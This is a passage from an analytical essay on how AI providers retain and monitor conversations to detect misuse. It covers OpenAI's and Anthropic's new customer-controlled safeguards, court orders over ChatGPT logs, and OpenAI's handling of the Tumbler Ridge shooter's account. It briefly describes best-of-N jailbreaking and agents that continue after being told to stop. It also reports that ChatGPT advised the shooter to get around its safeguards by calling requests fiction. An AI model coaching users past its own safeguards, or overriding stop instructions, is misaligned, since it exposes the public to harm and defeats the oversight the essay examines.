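Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Each version may look like a clumsy question on its own. Software can recognise the attack by comparing them, but not if the provider deletes each request after answering it. Anthropic expects espionage and extortion campaigns to show up in the same way.

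OpenAI described the same problem. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Stolen passwords and access keys cause a related problem, which Anthropic says it has already seen among its business customers. A thief with an engineer's access key can send requests that each look like the engineer's normal work.

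These examples show that the software needs some memory, but they don't show how much it needs or who should hold the records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular. A patient attacker could spread an attack over several months.

Anthropic also barred its staff from reading the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after software has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless software has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. As written, these limits are much stricter than any the FDA applied when it monitored its scientists.

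### What regulated firms objected to

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company wrote that the rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one, but was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that customers generally understood the safety argument but that many could not easily use a model on those terms. A firm that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. Many regulated firms also follow strict rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information and drug safety reports. Their own investigators have the training and clearance to read this material.

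Suppose a law firm's agent summarises a client's confession to help prepare a defence. If software flags the summary and an Anthropic reviewer opens it, the confession has reached someone the client never agreed to tell. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient has changed, and that is a problem even if the reviewer means well.

The firms objected to someone else reading their logs, not to record-keeping itself. US brokers already have to keep business messages for three years, so 30 days is short by their standards. A system that let the firms read the logs themselves would satisfy most of them.

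### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced such a system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as a way to look for patterns across related interactions without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. The system looks for misuse by people and for agents that exceed their authority, such as one that continues after its user has told it to stop.

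The process begins with the automated checks that OpenAI already ran on each request. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, describes the next steps based on OpenAI's customer guide. If a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

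Automated systems then look for patterns across related records. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates in its own systems and can show OpenAI the content to appeal or explain that the work was legitimate.

The phrase "zero data retention" can therefore be misleading. OpenAI retains no content under this arrangement, but its customer must store it. Because the system also samples exchanges, some of the stored records will contain nothing suspicious.

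OpenAI also announced a second version, in which it stores the content on its own servers but the customer controls the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff hold no copy of those keys.

### How software can read what staff cannot

Software normally has to decrypt text before searching it for patterns. To keep its promise, OpenAI must let its software decrypt customers' records while preventing all staff from doing so.

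Giving the customer the encryption key solves part of the problem. OpenAI's general key-management feature, which is separate from Private Safety Processing, is an example. The customer keeps the key in its own cloud account and can restrict its use, as long as OpenAI can still use the key to encrypt and decrypt data. The customer can also revoke that permission, which locks OpenAI out. Until then, OpenAI's systems can decrypt the data, so a separate safeguard is needed to stop OpenAI employees from reading it.

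Confidential computing is one way to do that. The software runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the operator should be unable to inspect. Through remote attestation, the hardware proves to outsiders which code is running inside. A customer could set its key to work only for code it has approved. That code might read a month of conversations and send out only "cyberattack, high severity". Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper*, which describes a system for WhatsApp, explains that preventing unauthorised changes to the code also helps limit what a company can use the data for.

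In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that these technologies can offer stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, but the talk is about safety checks in general and does not establish which protections a particular OpenAI customer gets. It also lists problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because a provider has to keep improving its classifiers, and a customer who has checked one version of the code has to decide whether to trust the next.

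Outsiders are more cautious. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, discusses the use of sealed hardware with encrypted messaging apps. Those apps make a stricter promise than OpenAI does, that only the people in a conversation can read it, so the article's argument applies only partly to business logs. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers OpenAI's design feasible. He says that security teams have worked with indirect indicators for decades and that the hard part is verifying that the system does what the provider promises.

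### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic presented Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which brings together the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

A customer that uses the system in full stores the activity data in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where it controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the log of who has viewed the data. Anthropic's software analyses a "rolling window" of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen passwords or keys. It reports anything it finds to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud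 company for the storage.

Anthropic has not said how long the window is. The 30-day minimum remains its standard rule for these models, so the customer may well have to hold about a month of conversations. Anthropic also has not described a selection step like OpenAI's, which stores only referred or sampled exchanges. An employer using Anthropic's system may therefore end up with a much fuller record of its staff's requests.

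Anthropic's promise about its own staff is also worded more loosely. OpenAI says its personnel have no access to the content even after a flag, while Anthropic says only that no review by its employees is "required". Anthropic offers customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as three separate options, so a customer that chose only the storage might not have ruled out review by Anthropic. The announcement also does not specify whether Anthropic learns of a flag.

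### Where both systems stood by December

OpenAI began rolling out its system to API customers (those who connect their own software to its models) on 22 September, according to Convective. Anthropic followed later, and on 24 November *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that the first customers had its safeguards. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) and *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the public beta opened at about the same time.

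While they wait, some customers have zero retention again. Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible organisations to use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 without retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic calls this temporary and can withdraw it, for instance after misuse. Live safety checks still apply to every request.

This concession is hard to reconcile with the August risk report, in which Anthropic called retention essential. The company may have decided that internal use by businesses it knows is less risky than other use. It may also have worried about losing those customers to OpenAI. Either way, for several months it accepted a gap in detection that it had recently described as serious.

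OpenAI's terms contain more exceptions than its announcement suggests. As of late November, the terms let OpenAI make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer after giving written notice. OpenAI can then apply either "Private Retention" or "Safety Retention". Under Private Retention, it keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own servers, and nobody reads it unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

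Images are another exception. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. If the classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to check, even under zero retention. OpenAI already did this before it introduced the new system, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Classifiers make mistakes, so a reviewer could see an innocent medical photograph from a hospital.

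Some services are not eligible for zero retention, including OpenAI's dedicated interface for agents, which keeps monitoring logs for 30 days and the agent's working data until somebody deletes it. Developers can build agents through other interfaces that allow zero retention, but if such an agent sends data to an outside company's tool, that company's retention rules apply.

| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who holds the keys | Who receives a flag | Who may read the text |
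|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | Eligible customers can add their own | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with every option turned on | The customer's cloud account | The customer | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's cloud account | The customer, if it turns on its own keys | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | The customer decides; OpenAI's staff only if it shares the text |
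| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | The customer, according to the August announcement | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers | The terms mention no customer keys | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers, for flagged content |

### The appeal to insider-risk monitoring

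Anthropic cites precedent to support its system, writing that "enterprises have long applied monitoring for insider risk" and now want help improving their monitoring of agents.

This claim is probably true of the companies Anthropic consulted, which included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It is weaker for employers in general, many of which do not monitor their staff. Help Net Security describes the consultation as feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers.

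The precedent does suggest that a bank's insider-risk team can often judge an alert better than an outsider could. The team already knows how to handle alerts, and the bank trusts it with sensitive material. If the software flags a request to break into the bank's payment system, the team can quickly check whether the bank hired the person to test that system.

The dispute provides much less evidence that employees accept the monitoring. Anthropic says it designed the system with the experts who will use it every day, and lists security, product, compliance and delivery teams. It mentions no union or works council. Anthropic's customers complained that an outside company might read their secrets, and those customers' employees could make much the same complaint about their employers.

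An insider-risk tool mainly protects an organisation from its own staff, while Anthropic's monitoring also protects the public from people who misuse its models. Preventing a biological attack is a better reason to scan messages than most employers have. Anthropic's software also looks for a short list of things, whereas Microsoft Purview can start scoring an employee after a poor performance review. What Anthropic's software searches for is therefore easier to defend than what is searched for by the workplace monitoring Anthropic cites as a precedent. But the list limits only Anthropic's software, and an employer with a month of conversations in its own cloud account can search them for anything.

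### What changes for the employee

Suppose the employee in the mailbox example uses an agent running on Claude Fable 5, and her employer keeps no logs of its own. Under Anthropic's June rule, her complaint would stay on Anthropic's servers for 30 days. It contains nothing about weapons or hacking, so the software would probably not flag it and nobody would read it. Her manager would have no easy way to get it.

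Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the same complaint could be stored in her employer's cloud account, and the employer would decide who could open it. The June rule, which her employer considered a threat to confidentiality, may therefore have protected her better than the system that replaced it. If the employer already stored every prompt, as Microsoft Purview customers can, the change would make little difference to her.

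OpenAI's system might never store the complaint, since it keeps only exchanges that a classifier flags or a sampling rule selects. Convective explains that OpenAI's key alone cannot open a record once the customer has turned on its own keys. It is less clear whether the customer can open the record without OpenAI. If opening a record required both keys, and OpenAI released its key only for a misuse investigation, the employee would have real protection against a curious manager.

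She could also set off an alert without doing anything wrong. Suppose she has found a security flaw in her company's product and thinks managers are hiding it. She asks the agent how serious the flaw is. A few days later, worried about who might see her report, she asks which of the company's security tools can read her messages. This closely resembles the pattern Houze gave as an example of a possible attack. The full alert would go to her employer, the organisation she is preparing to report. Most flags for rare kinds of misuse are likely to be false, so cases like hers could make up a noticeable share of them.

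An approved reviewer at Anthropic might have read the two conversations, seen that she was not planning an attack, and closed the case without telling her employer. Regulated firms had good reasons not to want Anthropic's reviewers involved, but those reviewers did not work for the people she was complaining about.

In Europe, the law would restrict what her employer could do. An Italian employer would very probably need a union agreement to keep the full text of prompts for 30 days. A German works council could probably insist on negotiating too, because customer-controlled storage would let the employer access the records, which the employer in the Hamburg case could not do.

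Providers can set conditions on storage they do not own, as OpenAI already does by telling customers not to delete the stored records early. They could also require customers to send any alert about an employee to someone outside her line of management, and to use the records only to investigate misuse. Neither company mentions such a condition in its announcement.

She could avoid her employer's logs by using a personal account, but neither scheme covers consumer plans. OpenAI has never offered zero retention to its Free, Plus, Go or Pro users, and Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations before June. Her employer would not see the complaint, but the provider would have a copy, and a court could order the provider to keep it.

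### What oversight loses when the provider cannot read

Both systems improve on the oversight possible under ordinary zero retention, because the software can now find patterns it would otherwise miss. But they lose a benefit of Anthropic's June rule, which lets a person look at a flag. Anthropic says this helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Under OpenAI's system, the company may have to decide whether to restrict a customer's account when it knows only the category and severity of an alert. Acting on every serious alert would interrupt legitimate work, but waiting for the customer to explain would give a real attacker more time.

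The problem is worse when the customer is the attacker. A criminal group can register a company, and a member of a real company's security team can misuse the model and then close the alert. Both providers screen customers before granting zero retention, which should keep out most front companies but does little to stop a corrupt security analyst. OpenAI can also switch a customer it suspects to Safety Retention, but it must first warn the customer in writing, and the terms do not promise access to conversations from before the switch.

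Attacks that involve several customers are also harder to investigate. An attacker might use stolen keys from five companies and send a fifth of the requests through each. OpenAI could notice five similar alerts, but its analysts could not compare the text behind them unless all five companies agreed to share it. Anthropic justified retention by the need to connect activity across accounts, but it has not explained how well its software can do this when each customer stores its own data.

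Providers also learn from old records, as Anthropic did when it learned of the January break-in from stored transcripts. If the model had broken in while working for a bank under one of the new arrangements, the record might have expired after 30 days. The bank could have saved a copy only if someone had noticed in time. It would also have had reason not to report the break-in, since it could be sued if its agent attacked another company's computers.

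In the CBINEWS article, Gogia similarly says that OpenAI wants the vendor to hold the alert and the customer to hold the case, while Anthropic, before it changed course, wanted enough content to investigate the case itself. Customers now have to do the investigating. A large bank can probably manage this, but a company with two security staff may not even open every alert.

Providers could recover some of what they lose without reading everything. They could require a customer to preserve the records behind a severe alert, report within a few days whether the misuse was real, and let an independent investigator see the relevant text if the customer itself is under suspicion. An independent adjudicator of the kind Chan and colleagues suggested could decide when to allow that access. A bank that will not let Anthropic read its clients' documents might accept an outside lawyer whom both sides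 trust.

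## ChatGPT records in court and in police referrals

A personal ChatGPT account would hide the complaint in the mailbox example from the employer, but OpenAI may not control who else reads it. In May 2025 a US judge ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. Another order required it to give 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, to newspapers that were suing it. In February 2026 OpenAI was criticized for the opposite, keeping a conversation too private. It had banned the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, eight months before she killed eight people, but had not told the police.

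### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted to search ChatGPT's stored answers for copies of their articles and feared losing evidence each time a user deleted a chat. In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to order "wholesale preservation" of the chat logs. But she asked OpenAI whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them.

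By May OpenAI still had not told her whether it would, and the publishers had argued that the number of deleted chats was significant. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it. The order was two pages long and had no end date.

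According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover the Enterprise plan or Edu, the version for universities. Customers with a zero retention agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had no record of their conversations to preserve.

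OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. It also no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In October it was still storing some users' data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open this data, and that it had not given the data to anyone.

OpenAI had told users that it would erase deleted chats within 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. Most deletion promises contain a similar exception, but few people have reason to think about it when they delete something.

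### The 20 million conversations

OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The publishers asked for a sample, and on 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million complete conversations. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) shows that she later ordered it to give the same logs to class-action plaintiffs as well. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld both orders on 5 January 2026.

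The main dispute was over relevance. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Wang rejected this. Her decision makes sense if the publishers need to know how common copying is, because they would also have to count the conversations without copying. Those conversations may also support OpenAI's argument that its use of the articles was fair, by showing that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things.

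To protect users' privacy, the court relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order, which limits who can see the evidence and how they can use it. Stein also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped. According to the law firm Jones Walker, he found that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

Users did submit their chats, but they did so to get answers, not to help newspapers' lawyers. In Nissenbaum's framework, both the recipient and the terms of the exchange have changed. The people users write about, such as the two colleagues in the mailbox example, submitted nothing. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* also describes the objection that users had no part in the case and no chance to defend their information. Removing names offers some protection, because a copyright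 lawyer in New York probably wouldn't recognise the employee's complaint, though a co-worker might.

Before any judge considered privacy, retention terms had largely determined whose conversations were at risk of disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew the sample at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, excluding business, university and API customers.

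| Product | When OpenAI normally deletes conversations | Did the May 2025 order apply? | Could the 20 million include them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Within 30 days of the user deleting them | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team, later called Business | Within 30 days of the user deleting them | Yes | No |
| API without zero retention | After 30 days, for standard logs | Yes | No |
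| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | On a schedule the customer's administrators choose | No | No |
| API with zero retention | It never stores them | No | No |

The sample could therefore include someone who used the free version in 2023 and never cleared their history, but not someone who deleted everything in 2024, because OpenAI had already erased those chats. If a person deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI still held it but had not handed it over.

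Neither order covered employers with Enterprise plans, but anyone who sues such an employer can ask it directly for the logs it controls. Those logs could help or harm an employee. If the employee in the mailbox example lost her job after complaining, she might want to see what her manager had asked the company's agent to write about her.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles. In July the publishers asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for the publishers' content. Such accusations give other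 companies' lawyers a reason to advise keeping more records, even when privacy advisers recommend keeping fewer.

### Privilege and search warrants

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the 2025 order by proposing an "AI privilege", as VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege* reports. Legal privilege lets people keep certain conversations out of court, such as those in which they ask a lawyer for advice. Altman thought conversations with an AI should have similar protection. US courts have not created such a privilege, but two rulings in February 2026 considered whether existing protections could cover AI conversations.

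In *United States v. Heppner*, an executive facing fraud charges used Claude to work on his defence and shared the results with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not apply. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to others, including the authorities, so the executive could not expect confidentiality. Rakoff also rejected a claim of work-product protection, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit, because the lawyers had not told their client to use Claude.

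A magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case in which the plaintiff had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare. The judge ruled that work-product protection applied. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool, so typing material into it did not count as revealing that material to an opponent.

The rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the Michigan plaintiff was acting as their own lawyer, while the New York executive had lawyers who had not asked for the work. Neither ruling binds other courts. The complaint in the mailbox example would probably have no protection under either ruling unless the employee was already preparing to sue. Rakoff also relied on the privacy policy, so a provider's terms could affect whether a court treats a conversation as confidential. A business contract that promises secrecy would weaken that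 part of the reasoning, but Claude would still not be a lawyer.

Privilege does not stop police from seeking most chats. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first known US federal warrant for OpenAI user data based on the user's prompts. The suspect in a child abuse investigation had described some harmless ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent, and investigators asked OpenAI who had entered them. The same month, federal prosecutors cited ChatGPT prompts in the case against a man accused of starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles.

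A warrant at least requires investigators to persuade a judge before they see the records. When a provider monitors chats itself, its staff may find something alarming that no investigator has asked about.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's most direct account is a letter to the Canadian government from its vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026). In June 2025 the company's automated system detected an account that later proved to belong to Jesse Van Rootselaar. Human reviewers considered whether the account had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

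Other accounts suggest that the decision was contested. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese technology report, the Wall Street Journal found that Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence several times and that employees had debated calling the police. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). This claim rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, and no court has tested it. The allegation is compatible with O'Leary's letter, since leaders could have overruled their staff by insisting on the threshold.

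On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed. OpenAI gave the police details of that account.

British Columbia argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The RCMP (Royal Canadian Mounted Police) is the town's police force. A call in June 2025 might have led officers to visit the family or look for guns. But police had already been to the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that they later returned. They might have treated a report about a chatbot as one more concern, or as a reason to act. The attack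 came eight months later, which makes it especially hard to tell whether a call would have prevented it.

### What OpenAI, Canada and the courts did next

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria several months earlier. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for reviewers to refer the account, and mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of users who return after a ban.

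OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process in more detail. Software flags a conversation, and trained reviewers read it alongside the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. They escalate the most worrying cases for deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Altman apologised to the town that spring for not alerting the police.

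Canadian ministers wanted OpenAI to review past cases as well as set new criteria for future ones. In March Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the previous year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Solomon said Altman had agreed, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. In April Solomon said that Canada's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*.

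In June the government introduced Bill C-34. According to DLA Piper (2026), the bill would cover social media and AI chatbots, and a new regulator would enforce it. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the bill would require crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. British Columbia welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

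Victims and their families have sued OpenAI in California, and the province filed its own suit on 21 September. It is seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

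Much of that history is becoming public anyway. On 3 December District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of advice about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it.

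Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. The Act, which is part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, restricts when providers can disclose customers' messages, including to the police. She did not rule that it can never cover chatbots. But if other courts decide that it doesn't, users would lose an important legal protection against disclosure of their chats to the government, and would have to rely more on the Constitution and the provider's own policy.

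OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. It filed the request weeks before 7 December, the date given in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A less redacted version of the filing came out that day. The company argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. It also says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

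Those figures help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, although Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT also advised her on evading its safeguards. They are less helpful to OpenAI against the claim that it failed to warn, because more than 1,800 refusals to one person would be a strong signal if anyone was counting them. Some of those refusals may have been on the second account, which OpenAI missed.

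### The case for a duty to report

An AI company may know about a planned attack when nobody else does. Requiring it to call the police when its reviewers believe someone is about to kill people seems a modest demand. The decision now depends largely on company policy. OpenAI did not refer the June 2025 account to the police under the threshold it used then, but would have under its later one, though the law had not changed. A legal standard would be public, apply to every provider, and not depend on whether a company worried about losing customers by reporting them.

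CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that restricting young people's access to chatbots would leave this gap. Van Rootselaar was an adult by the time of the attack, and an age limit does not specify what a company should do about an alarming conversation.

The closest legal model is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. The therapist in that case had told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. He killed Tatiana Tarasoff about two months later. A duty that ends with a call to the police may therefore achieve little unless the police can assess the threat and act on it.

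### False reports and people who stay silent

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so even a careful process could send police to many innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 500 million users are planning an attack. If the company reports 90% of them and wrongly reports one in 50,000 of the others, police receive 900 useful reports and about 10,000 mistaken ones. When an office alert is false, someone usually loses some privacy, but a false report of a planned shooting could bring armed officers to the home of a person already in distress.

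According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar that she could get around its safeguards by presenting scenarios as fictional. Reviewers will miss people who follow that advice if they dismiss anything labelled as fiction, but they will report novelists if they disregard the label. OpenAI's newer criteria, which don't require a target or a date, should catch more real plans but will probably also catch more people who are only angry or frightened.

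Fear of being reported to the police could also stop people from asking for help. A young man with violent thoughts may type them into a chatbot because he is too ashamed to tell another person, and the chatbot may persuade him to see a doctor. If he expects a police visit, he may say nothing, or switch to an unmonitored model on his own computer.

There is some evidence of this effect among therapists. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states with different rules and found that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study, and states differ in many other ways, but it is a reason to doubt that more warnings must mean fewer deaths. ChatGPT may be different because its users can't see who is reviewing their messages and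 may not think about it.

Penalties can make over-reporting worse. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article, argues that unclear duties, combined with fines of up to 3% of global revenue, would push AI companies to act as intermediaries between users and police. If the law punishes a missed report but not a mistaken one, a company will report whenever it is in doubt. OpenAI also has users in countries where police treat political dissent as a threat, and where a rule that seems reasonable in Canada would be dangerous.

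A narrow duty to report is easier to defend than a broad one. It could apply only after a trained person has read the conversation and found a serious, credible threat to someone's life. The company would send only the relevant messages, publish the number of reports it makes, and have legal protection for honest mistakes, whether it wrongly reported someone or wrongly decided not to. Police could pass some reports to a mental health crisis team. These limits would not guarantee a different outcome in a case like Tumbler Ridge, because the dispute there was over whether the threat was credible.

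### How knowing creates pressure to act

The flag and the staff debate are central to the claims against OpenAI. If it had never scanned Van Rootselaar's chats, the families could still argue that it should have, but not that it knew and stayed silent. OpenAI's knowledge is also at issue in a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what the attacker planned.

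Several existing laws require companies to report illegal material or suspected crimes only once they know about them. US law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but does not require them to search for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to notify the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is debatable whether a company that runs a chatbot counts as such a host.

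Like the duties to report AI incidents, these rules give a company a reason not to monitor conversations. Lawmakers could also require monitoring, but the company would then be searching private conversations on the government's behalf, which in the US could trigger the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) similarly lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights the bill may engage.

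Once a company has acted on a flag, a court can also hold it to that decision. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her. In September, two users filed a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI misled them by letting outside companies' staff read conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI is therefore being sued both for having people read chats and for not acting on what its reviewers read.

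The purposes of the review have also widened. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI said in 2025 that it might report threats against other people but, to respect privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that later that year Altman was considering calling the authorities about young people who seriously discussed suicide if the company could not reach their parents. Solomon then asked OpenAI to apply a new standard for police referrals to flags it had collected under an old one. Each step has an understandable purpose, but a user writing in 2025 could not have known what rule the company would apply to those messages in 2026.

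Employers can face the same pressure. Suppose the employee in the mailbox example tells the office agent that her manager makes her so angry she could kill him. The company would never hear about the remark if she made it to a friend at lunch, but if software flags it and an analyst reads it, a lawyer could later question the decision to close the alert. Ontario's workplace safety law, for instance, requires employers to take reasonable precautions if they become aware that domestic violence may put a worker at risk in the workplace. An employer that bought the software to stop data leaks may end up assessing, with little training, whether its staff are dangerous.

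Governments may also get AI companies' records without waiting for a report. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Evaluators need records of a model's tests and actions to judge how it behaves, but they rarely need to know what a named person asked it. Congress could give them the test records and require a warrant before they pass any user's conversation to the police.
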